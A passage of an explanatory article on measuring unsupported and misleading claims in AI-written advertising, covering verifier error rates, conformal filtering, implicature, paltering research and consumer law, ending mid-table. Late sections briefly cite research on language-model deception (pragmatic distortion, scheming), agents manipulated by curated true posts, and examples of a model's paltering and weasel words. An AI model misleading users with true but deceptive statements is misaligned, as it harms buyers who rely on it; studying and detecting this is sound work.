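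It is better to measure recall against the source. Jafari and colleagues extract a list of facts from reference documents and ask a model which of them the text covers. The vacuum's sheet contains five facts: two battery times, that the vacuum is compatible with a HEPA filter, that the filter costs extra, and the noise level. The advertisement correctly conveys only the compatibility, so its recall is 20%. The list of uncovered facts is worth reading, though low recall isn't a fault in itself, since advertisements have to be selective.

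F1 at K does nothing about padding, because ten repetitions of a true statement count as ten supported claims. Jiang and colleagues remove the padding before verification. Their program starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anything of the kind, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim c a weight:

w(c) = −log P(c, given the obvious statements)

A claim that follows from the obvious statements has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. The program then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, provided that no claim in the set entails another. If "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" is in the set, "Michael Collins was a pilot" is left out. The last column of the table shows the precision of the claims that remain. Normal writing loses little precision, while the precision of the padded texts falls below that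 of normal writing.

An advertiser could write its own list of obvious statements, such as "the vacuum cleans floors". But this method gives surprising claims more weight, and a dull one, such as the length of the guarantee, may matter more to the buyer.

### Giving more weight to claims that matter

Two new advertisements for the vacuum both correctly state the two battery times, the compatibility with a HEPA filter and the noise level. Advertisement A adds that the box is recycled cardboard, which the sheet doesn't mention. Advertisement B adds that a HEPA filter comes in the box, which the sheet contradicts.

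| | Advertisement A | Advertisement B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Unsupported claim | The box is recycled cardboard | The box contains a HEPA filter |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Precision with weights | 92% | 80% |

Someone with a dust allergy might choose the vacuum because of B's false claim and then have to buy the filter separately. Few buyers would care about the cardboard. The last row gives the packaging claim a weight of 1 and every other claim a weight of 3, then divides the weight of the supported claims by the total weight. B now scores lower, as it should, but its score is still fairly high, and would be higher in a longer text with more true claims.

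A stricter rule fails any text that contains an unsupported vital claim. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested such a rule on answers to 6,733 queries. They had a model falsify the most important piece of information in each answer and change as little else as possible. For questions with a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, this lowered ordinary precision only from 82.6% to 76.6%, but the share of answers that failed the stricter rule rose from 45.0% to 89.5%.

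The strict rule therefore detects the damage much better, but it also fails 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of those answers probably contained real errors, and others may have failed because the verifier was wrong.

Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from, but they had a model label each claim's importance to the user's question, regardless of whether the claim was true. An advertisement doesn't answer a question, so the company has to decide what matters to a buyer. Price, safety, performance and what comes in the box are obvious candidates. It is best for the company to settle this list, like the ranking of sources, before anyone sees the verdicts.

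### How errors add up over a text

A small error rate per claim can become a large one per text. If a verifier wrongly flags a supported claim with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among n supported claims is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an entirely faithful text with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of failing a rule that allows no flags. Twenty claims is realistic for a product page, since *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports an average of 23 claims in answers of 14 sentences. A short advertisement with four supported claims would have a 19% chance of a false flag. At false-alarm rates of 10% to 20%, roughly the range of the verifiers compared in the previous section, the chance for 20 claims is 88% to 99%.

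To keep the chance of any false flag in a 20-claim text at 10%, the verifier could wrongly flag only about one in 190 supported claims.

In practice, errors aren't independent. A verifier that misreads one column of a specification table may get every claim about that column wrong. Clustering concentrates the errors in fewer texts. In the extreme case, where the verifier gets either all 20 claims right or all 20 wrong, only 5% of texts would contain a false flag. The average is one false flag per text whether or not errors cluster, so the reviewers' workload stays the same.

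Misses add up in the same way. If a verifier misses 20% of unsupported claims, it has a 49% chance of missing at least one in a text that contains three, again assuming independent errors.

### Correcting a measured rate

When a company wants to know how often its model adds unsupported claims, it can correct the verifier's count for known error rates. The correction needs two quantities:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags.
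- **Specificity:** the share of supported claims that the verifier passes.

Let t be the true share of unsupported claims. The verifier flags some of these correctly, and it also flags some of the supported claims by mistake. The measured rate m is the sum of the two:

m = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with t gives:

m = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

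Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of claims, the true rate of unsupported claims is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. In a batch of 1,000 claims, about 67 are unsupported, and the verifier flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 supported claims, so nearly half of its 100 flags are false.

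Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. Their version measures the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap roles. With the verifier in the example, the uncorrected rate is too high when fewer than 20% of claims are unsupported and too low when more than 20% are.

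When unsupported claims are rare, as in some studies of product marketing, the result depends heavily on specificity, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags among the supported claims. In the table, the measured rate stays at 10% and one property of the verifier changes at a time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 2.8% |
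| 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 10.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.9% |

Raising the specificity from 0.90 to 0.98 increases the estimated share of unsupported claims from zero to more than 10%, but a much larger change in sensitivity shifts the estimate by less than two percentage points.

Specificity is also an estimate, based on claims that people have labelled. If a company measures both rates on 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to about 11% in this example, even if the verifier checks an unlimited number of new claims. They also show how to divide the labelling between supported and unsupported claims to narrow the interval. When few claims are unsupported, most labels should go to supported ones.

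With 200 labels, the company might do better without the verifier. If people label 200 randomly chosen claims from the advertisements, they can estimate a true rate of 6.7% with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they assessed on a benchmark of chatbot answers was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling with the same number of labels. The verifier becomes more attractive if the company reuses its labels for many batches, but this is reasonable only while the verifier keeps making the same kinds of errors.

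### Comparing two models

A company choosing between two copywriting models may only need to know which one adds fewer unsupported claims. If the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' texts, the false-alarm term cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The bracket is positive for any verifier that does better than chance, so the measured difference has the same direction as the true one but is smaller. With the verifier in the example, a true difference of four points appears as three. In a small sample, a small difference can still appear in the wrong direction.

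The assumption of equal errors can easily fail. One model might paraphrase the product sheet while the other copies its phrases, and a verifier may confirm paraphrases less reliably. Suppose 6% of the first model's claims are unsupported and 8% of the second's. If the verifier's specificity is 0.93 on the first model's texts and 0.97 on the second's, the measured rates are 11.4% and 9.2%, so the first model appears to make unsupported claims more often when it actually makes them less often.

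Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but when Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower. The quantity in the bracket was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's deficit to 33.0 points, because dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in those rates.

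Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ. A more robust correction starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It correctly found Gemma ahead but put the lead at about 15 points.

### Removing claims to meet an error limit

The methods so far measure errors without changing the text. Conformal filtering deletes the claims with the lowest confidence scores until the text meets a chosen error limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced the approach for language models. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, it works as follows:

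1. Collect a calibration set of texts, split them into claims, and label each claim as supported or not.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as a verifier's estimate that the source supports it.
3. For each text, find the lowest cut-off at which every claim scoring above it is supported.
4. Choose an error limit α. With n calibration texts, sort their cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
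5. In each new text, delete every claim that doesn't score above this cut-off, and join the rest into a new text.

For example, with 99 calibration advertisements and an error limit of 10%, the company would use the 90th cut-off. At least 90% of new advertisements should then contain no unsupported claims. The limit applies to whole texts, so it already accounts for errors adding up across claims.

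The method can remove much of the content. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested it on answers to questions. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With a 5% error limit, this rose to between 96% and 97%, but only 4% to 31% of the claims remained. Many answers were left empty, which counts as fully supported. In one setting, 96.4% of answers counted as fully supported, but only 9.7% of all answers contained any claims, and only 71.7% of those were fully supported.

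Better confidence scores or more calibration texts might reduce this trade-off. The score in that test measured only how close in meaning a claim, the question and the retrieved passages were. The test also used just 30 calibration texts, so with a 5% limit the standard rule would use the strictest of the 30 cut-offs. But in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) again found that stricter limits left fewer claims and more empty answers, this time with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna.

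For the guarantee to hold, the labels in the calibration set must be right, and the new texts must resemble the calibration texts as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the new material differed from the calibration data or contained distracting information. A company that calibrates on texts about vacuum cleaners therefore can't rely on the guarantee when it advertises food supplements.

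Even when both assumptions hold, the limit applies only to the average over all texts. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) warns that reliability can vary by topic. With a 10% limit, for example, the error rate might be 2% for chargers and 30% for supplements. That paper and later work, such as *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), develop versions of the method that adjust for topic or set the limit separately for each group.

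Deleting low-scoring claims from persuasive text can leave the reader worse informed, even if every remaining claim is supported. For example, "works with a HEPA filter" might be kept while "the filter costs extra" is deleted. Conditions should stay attached to their claims here too.

### When to send a claim to a person

Whether a claim deserves human review depends on the chance that it is unsupported and on the harm it would do. Review is worthwhile when:

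chance that the claim is unsupported × cost of the error > cost of the review

In the worked example, the verifier passed 900 of the 1,000 claims, and about 13 of those (1.5%) were unsupported. Suppose a review costs £1 and a wrong price costs £200 in refunds. The expected loss from a price claim that passes is about £3, so a person should still check it. If a wrong packaging claim costs £10 to put right, the expected loss is 15p for a claim that passes and about £5 for one the verifier flags, so only the flagged ones need review. These sums assume that the verifier is equally reliable on prices and packaging, which a company would have to test.

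Claims with confidence scores near the cut-off, or on which two verifiers disagree, are also good candidates, because they are more likely than average to be unsupported. Vital claims with the verdict "not in the source" are good candidates too, since the product team may know of evidence the sheet omits.

The reviewer should see the original sentence and the full source as well as the verifier's reason. In *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) traced the causes of 30 wrong results from a tool that checks claims against the web. The search for evidence caused 53% of them, badly formed claims 27%, and the verdict step only 20%. Searching matters less when the source is a one-page product sheet, but a reviewer who sees only the extracted claim could still approve "runs for up to 40 minutes" without noticing that the advertisement said "at full power".

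A person should also check a random sample of the claims that passed, including the unimportant ones. Checking flagged claims reveals only the verifier's false alarms. Without the sample, the company can't tell how many unsupported claims the verifier misses, or whether that number has changed since the company switched to a new copywriting model.

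## How literally true statements mislead

Even a perfect verifier would pass "HEPA-ready", although some buyers will wrongly infer that the box includes the filter, which is sold separately. A claim-by-claim check doesn't examine the inferences buyers draw.

### From "HEPA-ready" to "includes a HEPA filter"

The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of extra meaning implicature: what a statement conveys to a reader beyond what it literally says. Grice's account begins with the observation that conversation is usually to some degree cooperative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains. People expect each other to contribute what the exchange requires. Grice divided this expectation into four groups of maxims:

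- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice also described how a listener works out an implicature. For the vacuum, the steps would run roughly like this:

1. The advertiser has written that the vacuum is ready for a HEPA filter.
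2. The reader has no reason to think that the advertiser is ignoring the maxims.
3. A buyer with a dust allergy needs a filter, not just a place to put one. If the filter cost extra, a cooperative writer would have mentioned it. The line is therefore relevant and informative enough only if the filter comes with the vacuum.
4. The advertiser can foresee that readers will think this and has done nothing to stop them.
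5. So the advertiser means, or is at least willing to let readers think, that the box includes a filter.

A writer can cancel an implicature without contradiction. "HEPA-ready" suggests that the box contains a filter, but adding "(filter sold separately)" is consistent with it. Adding the same words to "Includes a HEPA filter" would be a contradiction. A verifier that tests for entailment passes "HEPA-ready" even when the box contains no filter, because the phrase doesn't entail that a filter is included.

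The third step is the weakest, because a seller and a buyer have different interests. A buyer who expects advertisers to keep quiet about drawbacks could infer from their silence that the filter costs extra. Television buyers in the 2000s had reason to be this wary, since an "HD ready" set could show high-definition pictures but often needed a separate receiver to get them. Whether a phrase misleads therefore depends on what its readers know and expect, and a checker can't learn that from a product sheet.

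### Common routes to a false impression

The detergent, doctor and cold-pill examples in this table are adapted from *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, a review by Harris, a psychologist who spent years studying how people understand advertisements.

| Route | Wording | What readers may conclude | What may be the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | "Runs for 40 minutes" | It runs for 40 minutes in normal use | It does so only in eco mode |
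| Open comparison | "Makes your clothes cleaner" | Cleaner than other brands do | Cleaner than washing without detergent |
| "Up to" figure | "Up to 50% off" | Many items are about half price | One item is half price |
| Selective evidence | "75% of the doctors recommend our brand" | Most doctors recommend it | The company asked four doctors, all relatives of its owner |
| Suggested cause | "Don't catch colds this winter. Take our pills." | The pills prevent colds | The pills have no effect on colds |
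| Order of presentation | "Lee became mayor. Crime fell by 10%." | Crime fell after Lee took office | It fell the year before |

Literally true statements can mislead because readers expect writers to follow Grice's maxims. Readers assume that a condition doesn't exist if the writer doesn't mention it (Quantity), that neighbouring sentences are related (Relation), and that events happened in the order the writer tells them (Manner).

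Splitting the text into claims can remove what makes it misleading. The lines about Lee become two claims, and election records and crime figures would support both. The cold-pill line consists of two instructions, and the selection step discards instructions, so the line may never reach the verifier.

Harris lists other devices too. A hedge weakens a claim but barely weakens the impression it gives. A toothpaste that "fights cavities" can do so without preventing any. A negative question can also imply a claim. An ad that asks whether good leather isn't important for your family's shoes suggests that the advertised shoes have it. Harris also notes that a false statement may mislead nobody, as when an advertiser promises that a pair of jeans will make you fly off into the sunset.

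### Memory for implied advertising claims

In one of Harris's typical experiments, students heard 24 recorded advertisements for invented products. Half stated their main claim directly, and half only implied it. One version said that Eradicold Pills, taken as directed, would get the listener through a winter without colds. The other told listeners to get through the winter without colds and, in a separate sentence, to take the pills. The students then rated 48 sentences from memory on a scale of 1 (false) to 5 (true). They often remembered the implied claims as facts, and frequently couldn't tell whether they had heard a claim stated or implied.

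*An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength of Inferences about Products* (Harris, McCoy and colleagues, 1987) put 16 slogans into a story about a drive through traffic. Each of 103 students read eight slogans that stated a claim ("Eradicold cures the flu") and eight that implied one ("Eradicold fights the flu"). In a later multiple-choice test, the students picked a directly stated claim for 45% of the slogans that had only implied one, and an implied claim for 33% of the slogans that had stated one.

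Harris and colleagues describe the opposite mistake as much less common, but a rate of one third is still high. Forgetting and guessing probably explain much of both error rates, so the gap of 11 percentage points better indicates how often people remembered an implication as a statement. The gap was 14 points in a follow-up with 35 students who took only the multiple-choice test.

Later studies support this. Searleman and Carter (1988), in *The effectiveness of different types of pragmatic implications found in commercials*, played 16 commercials to 40 students. The students often treated implied claims as stated, and four types of implication misled them to different degrees. Gupta (2025), in *The Impact of Direct and Implied Claims in Advertising*, found that people identified implied claims less accurately and more slowly than direct ones.

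One weakness of such tests is that the question itself may suggest the inference. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that people with little interest in an advertisement may complete an unfinished claim only when a researcher asks about it, which makes it look as if the advertisement had deceived them. More interested readers complete the claim while they read, so paying attention doesn't protect them from every kind of misleading claim. It does help with small print, which deceived only the less interested readers because avoiding the mistake required close reading.

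In Harris's experiments, students who only read or heard instructions about unwarranted inferences did no better than students who got none. Students who practised spotting the inferences in sample advertisements, and answered aloud, improved.

### Paltering in negotiations

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies how people choose their words to mislead in negotiations, whereas advertising experiments show only what readers infer. It defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Paltering differs from a lie because the statements are true, and from a lie of omission because the speaker does more than stay silent.

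In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, who secretly worked for the researchers, planned to develop it commercially. When the owner asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Owners who expected commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
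|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and the differences in their results were not statistically significant. A verifier with access to the developer's records would have marked the palter as supported.

People also seem more willing to palter than to lie. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could admit the problems or claim there had never been any; the other could admit them or say truthfully that the car had started in freezing weather the week before. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale, the palter 60% and the truth 30%. Yet 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

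People who palter tend to judge themselves more kindly than the people they mislead do. In a later negotiation between 98 pairs of participants, the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to be honest. The buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated those buyers' honesty at 2.8. A copywriter who defends a line because every word is true may likewise underestimate how dishonest customers would find it.

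In that experiment, buyers told to palter and buyers told to be honest made almost the same average profit when failed negotiations were counted. Those told to palter made $1.6 million more when they reached a deal, but 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% for the other group.

Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. Of these, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies in at least some. This survey needs more caution than the experiments. Co-author Francesca Gino later lost tenure at Harvard after the university found research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where the co-authors report who handled the data, three say that Gino helped collect the data for this survey but not for any of the other studies, and the fourth didn't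 know.

In the negotiation, the owner of the land asked a direct question, whereas advertisers usually volunteer their claims. In another experiment, participants judged their own paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when they had volunteered the information. A shop's chatbot comes closer to the case they judged more harshly when a customer asks whether a filter is included and it replies, "It's HEPA-ready."

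### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

A misleading but accurate text can do more harm than a false one if many more people see it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested this for news about COVID-19 vaccines in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They defined a text's impact as its effect on each viewer combined with the number of viewers.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers estimated the effect of headlines on each viewer. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories and measured how the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook in early 2021. The view counts came from Facebook's data.

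Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more per view, but received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views (0.3%). The health news service CIDRAP (2024) reports that the researchers estimated that flagged links lowered intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

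The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The headline let readers infer that the vaccine had killed the doctor, though it didn't say so. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline on Facebook probably never opened it.

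The 46-fold difference is an estimate that depends on several steps. The survey measured people's intentions just after they read a headline, not whether they later got vaccinated, and the researchers predicted the effect of most links without testing them. Some of the unflagged stories may also have been fair reports of real side effects rather than misleading, because the researchers grouped stories by whether they suggested that the vaccine was harmful. But the imbalance in views is so large that the main finding would hold despite sizeable errors in the predicted effects.

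### Whether misleading is less wrong than lying

Many people feel that a misleading truth is more acceptable than a lie. One defence of this view is that the listener shares responsibility because they drew a false conclusion that the speaker never stated.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul rejects the general rule that misleading is morally better than lying. Saul imagines a cook who uses peanut oil to try to kill a guest with a peanut allergy. If the guest asks about the food, truthfully answering that it contains no peanuts would be no less wicked than lying. A careless victim may share responsibility for being misled, but that doesn't excuse the person who takes advantage of the carelessness. Saul allows for exceptions such as courtrooms, where a trained questioner has the job of pressing for a clear answer. Someone who misleads to avoid lying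 may also sincerely, if mistakenly, be trying to act better, and that can be evidence of their character.

Critics have disputed this position. Clea Rees argues in *Better Lie!* (2014) that misleading is generally worse than lying because it abuses more trust. A liar relies on the listener only to accept what was said, while a misleader also relies on the listener to work out what was meant. Felix Timmermann and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *To Lie or to Mislead?* (2021) that liars commit themselves to something false, while misleaders avoid that commitment. This difference can make the lie morally worse, better or no different, depending on the case.

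The disagreement is about whether deception is wrong because of the false belief or because of how the speaker produces it. For a buyer with a dust allergy, the result is the same whether the advertiser wrote "HEPA-ready" or "includes a HEPA filter", but only the second wording makes a claim the buyer can hold the advertiser to. That difference seems real, but it also seems a weak excuse for an advertiser who chose "HEPA-ready" to avoid making the claim.

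### Implied claims in consumer law

US and EU consumer law focus on what an advertisement leads buyers to believe. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or buy. The FTC looks at both express and implied claims, and identifies the implied ones from the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, including how phrases and images appear together. It doesn't need to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive, so the test can be applied to generated copy without settling whether a language model can intend anything.

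The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes identify an implied claim just by reading the advertisement. In less clear cases, it requires outside evidence, such as a consumer survey, that reasonable people take the claim from the ad. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to make an ad deceptive. A correction in small print may not help. The Federal Register (2016) restates the rule that information needed to prevent deception must be prominent and clear enough to overcome the false impression.

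*Kraft v. FTC* (1992) shows how the test applies to a true statement. Kraft advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk, and linked the milk to the calcium that children need. The amount of milk was correct, so a check against Kraft's recipe would have passed that claim, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

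The FTC requires companies to have evidence for a claim before they publish it, whether the claim is express or implied. A "supported" verdict doesn't show that a company has this evidence, because the product sheet may list a battery life that nobody ever tested. A claim marked "not in the source" may still be lawful if the company already has good evidence elsewhere.

This duty can require substantial evidence even for a cautious-looking phrase such as "up to". In 2012, after cases against several window sellers, the FTC warned that many consumers take "up to" to mean they will get the maximum saving. It advised advertisers to have evidence that buyers are likely to achieve that maximum under normal circumstances.

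When a company sues a competitor over an advertisement, the distinction between false and misleading statements affects what it must prove. Under the Lanham Act, the federal law that Pizza Hut used against Papa John's, courts generally presume that a literally false advertisement deceives people. If the advertisement is true but misleading, the company suing usually has to show, often with a survey, that the advertisement deceived consumers or was likely to.

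Under Article 6 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a commercial practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about matters such as the product's main features or price. The practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The directive assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Article 7 covers traders who omit important information, hide it or present it unclearly.

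The directive also bans some practices outright, such as presenting rights that consumers already have by law as a special feature of a trader's offer. A shop would break this rule if it promoted "Comes with a two-year guarantee" as a special feature when the law requires every seller to give that guarantee, even though the statement is true. The EU handles evidence somewhat differently from the US. Article 12 lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient.

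### Political advertising

Neither the US nor the UK applies these consumer rules to election advertising. In the US, the FTC regulates commercial practices, while the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' advertisements, so a station can't reject one for being misleading or even false, though it may refuse advertisements from outside groups. A candidate can sue for defamation, but must prove that the other side knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

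Some states have tried to ban false campaign statements. Ohio's law led to a dispute in 2010, when an anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing the congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". Driehaus had voted for the Affordable Care Act, and the two sides disagreed about whether the act would pay for abortions. Driehaus complained to the state's election commission, and the group challenged Ohio's law in court. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2016, partly because it could punish statements on minor matters and didn't reliably settle complaints before the election.

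The UK regulates the placement of political advertising more tightly than its content. The Communications Act 2003 bans paid political advertisements on television and radio, although parties receive free broadcasts. Leaflets, posters and online advertisements are legal, but the Advertising Standards Authority's code exempts material whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. The code still covers charity appeals for donations, so the Authority can rule against a misleading appeal but not a misleading election leaflet.

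The UK's Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it. In 2010 an election court used this rule to remove the MP Phil Woolas, whose leaflets had falsely accused an opponent of seeking the support of violent extremists. The offence doesn't cover false statements about a candidate's policies, so a leaflet can report that a candidate voted against a pay rise for nurses and omit that the candidate had called for a larger one.

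## Detecting misleading impressions automatically

### Why separate verdicts miss a combined impression

A claim check scores each claim separately, so it can't detect a false impression created by the order of the claims. For example, "Lee became mayor. Crime fell by 10%" implies that crime fell after Lee took office. If it fell the year before, swapping the two sentences corrects the impression but doesn't change the score. Deleting a qualifier such as "filter sold separately" doesn't lower the score either, because the remaining claims are still supported.

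*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, separates fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implicature. Claim checks are built to find only fabrication, and some newer lie detectors have a similar limit by design. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, tries to identify statements that a model believes to be false, and its definition excludes statements that are misleading but true.

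Deception doesn't seem to be detectable from writing style alone. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, collected German and English arguments from people who either believed or didn't believe what they were arguing for. Models that had done well on older deception datasets did little better than chance on these. The language models classified most of the texts as honest, and in their explanations they often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. A checker therefore needs to compare the text with something else, such as the source or what readers come to believe.

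### True events in a misleading order

Zheng and colleagues tested whether existing methods detect when a text puts true events in the wrong order. Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 items, each based on a literary text or television transcript and a correct summary of it. GPT-4o mini listed the summary's events chronologically. A program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new story from it, adding one event at a time as if each had happened after the last. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy then goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

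The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, which depend on how much the program shuffles the events:

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events

At the easiest level, 80% to 90% of the pairs are in the wrong order, and at the hardest, 5% to 15% are. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so at the hardest level only three to six are reversed. Two people reviewed 200 of the misleading stories. They judged that at least 96% at each level changed the meaning of the original, and that at least 98% left the events themselves intact.

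The results are AUC scores, which give the percentage chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. Guessing would get 50. The last row shows a new method from Zheng and colleagues.

| Method | What it judges | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
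| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| SummaC, second version | Sentences | 56.54 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Atomic facts | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | Atomic facts and their order | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore does no better than guessing, which is expected because it ignores order. The same model still judges poorly when given the whole text, but it scores almost 14 points higher, so splitting the text removes information the model could have used.

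DoveScore adds a check on order to the usual procedure. It sorts the claims into events and descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", whose place in the text doesn't matter. After checking every claim against the source, it lists the supported events in the order the source gives and again in the order the text gives, and compares the two lists:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

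S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the share of descriptions that it supports, and α is the share of claims that are events. S_O is 1 minus the shuffle degree of the two lists. The two sentences about Lee are both supported events, so S_E is 1. They form only one pair, and it is in the wrong order, so S_O is 0 and the text's score falls from 100% to 0%.

DoveScore's average is 14.8 points above FActScore's with the same model, but only one point above that model's judgement of the whole text, and slightly below it at the hardest level. This is probably because a small reordering barely changes the score. With three to six of 45 pairs reversed, S_O is still between 0.87 and 0.93, and a single mistaken verdict elsewhere could change the score as much. DoveScore's advantage over a whole-text judgement is that its parts show whether the error is in the facts or in their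 order.

These results may not apply well to advertising. The texts are machine-written English stories of about 260 words, while most advertisements aren't stories. Order probably matters more in candidates' biographies and customer testimonials. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better at judging a whole text.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies feeds of true posts that coordinated producers select and arrange to lead a model reading them to a false conclusion. Its monitor treats a conclusion as grounded only if it necessarily follows from a single accurate post. This rule guards against conclusions that combine unrelated facts, but it would be too strict for advertising, where a correct conclusion may combine two facts, as a comparison of the vacuum's battery times does.

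### Misleading answers from shopping assistants

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied misleading text that is much closer to advertising. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth, and divide it into four main forms. The examples in the table come from GPT-4o mini, and the third column gives the likely result of a claim check.

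| Form | Example | Likely result of a claim check |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone." | The selection step discards it as puffery |
| Weasel words | "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." | Supported if the source mentions any such study |
| Paltering | "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of high risks | Supported |
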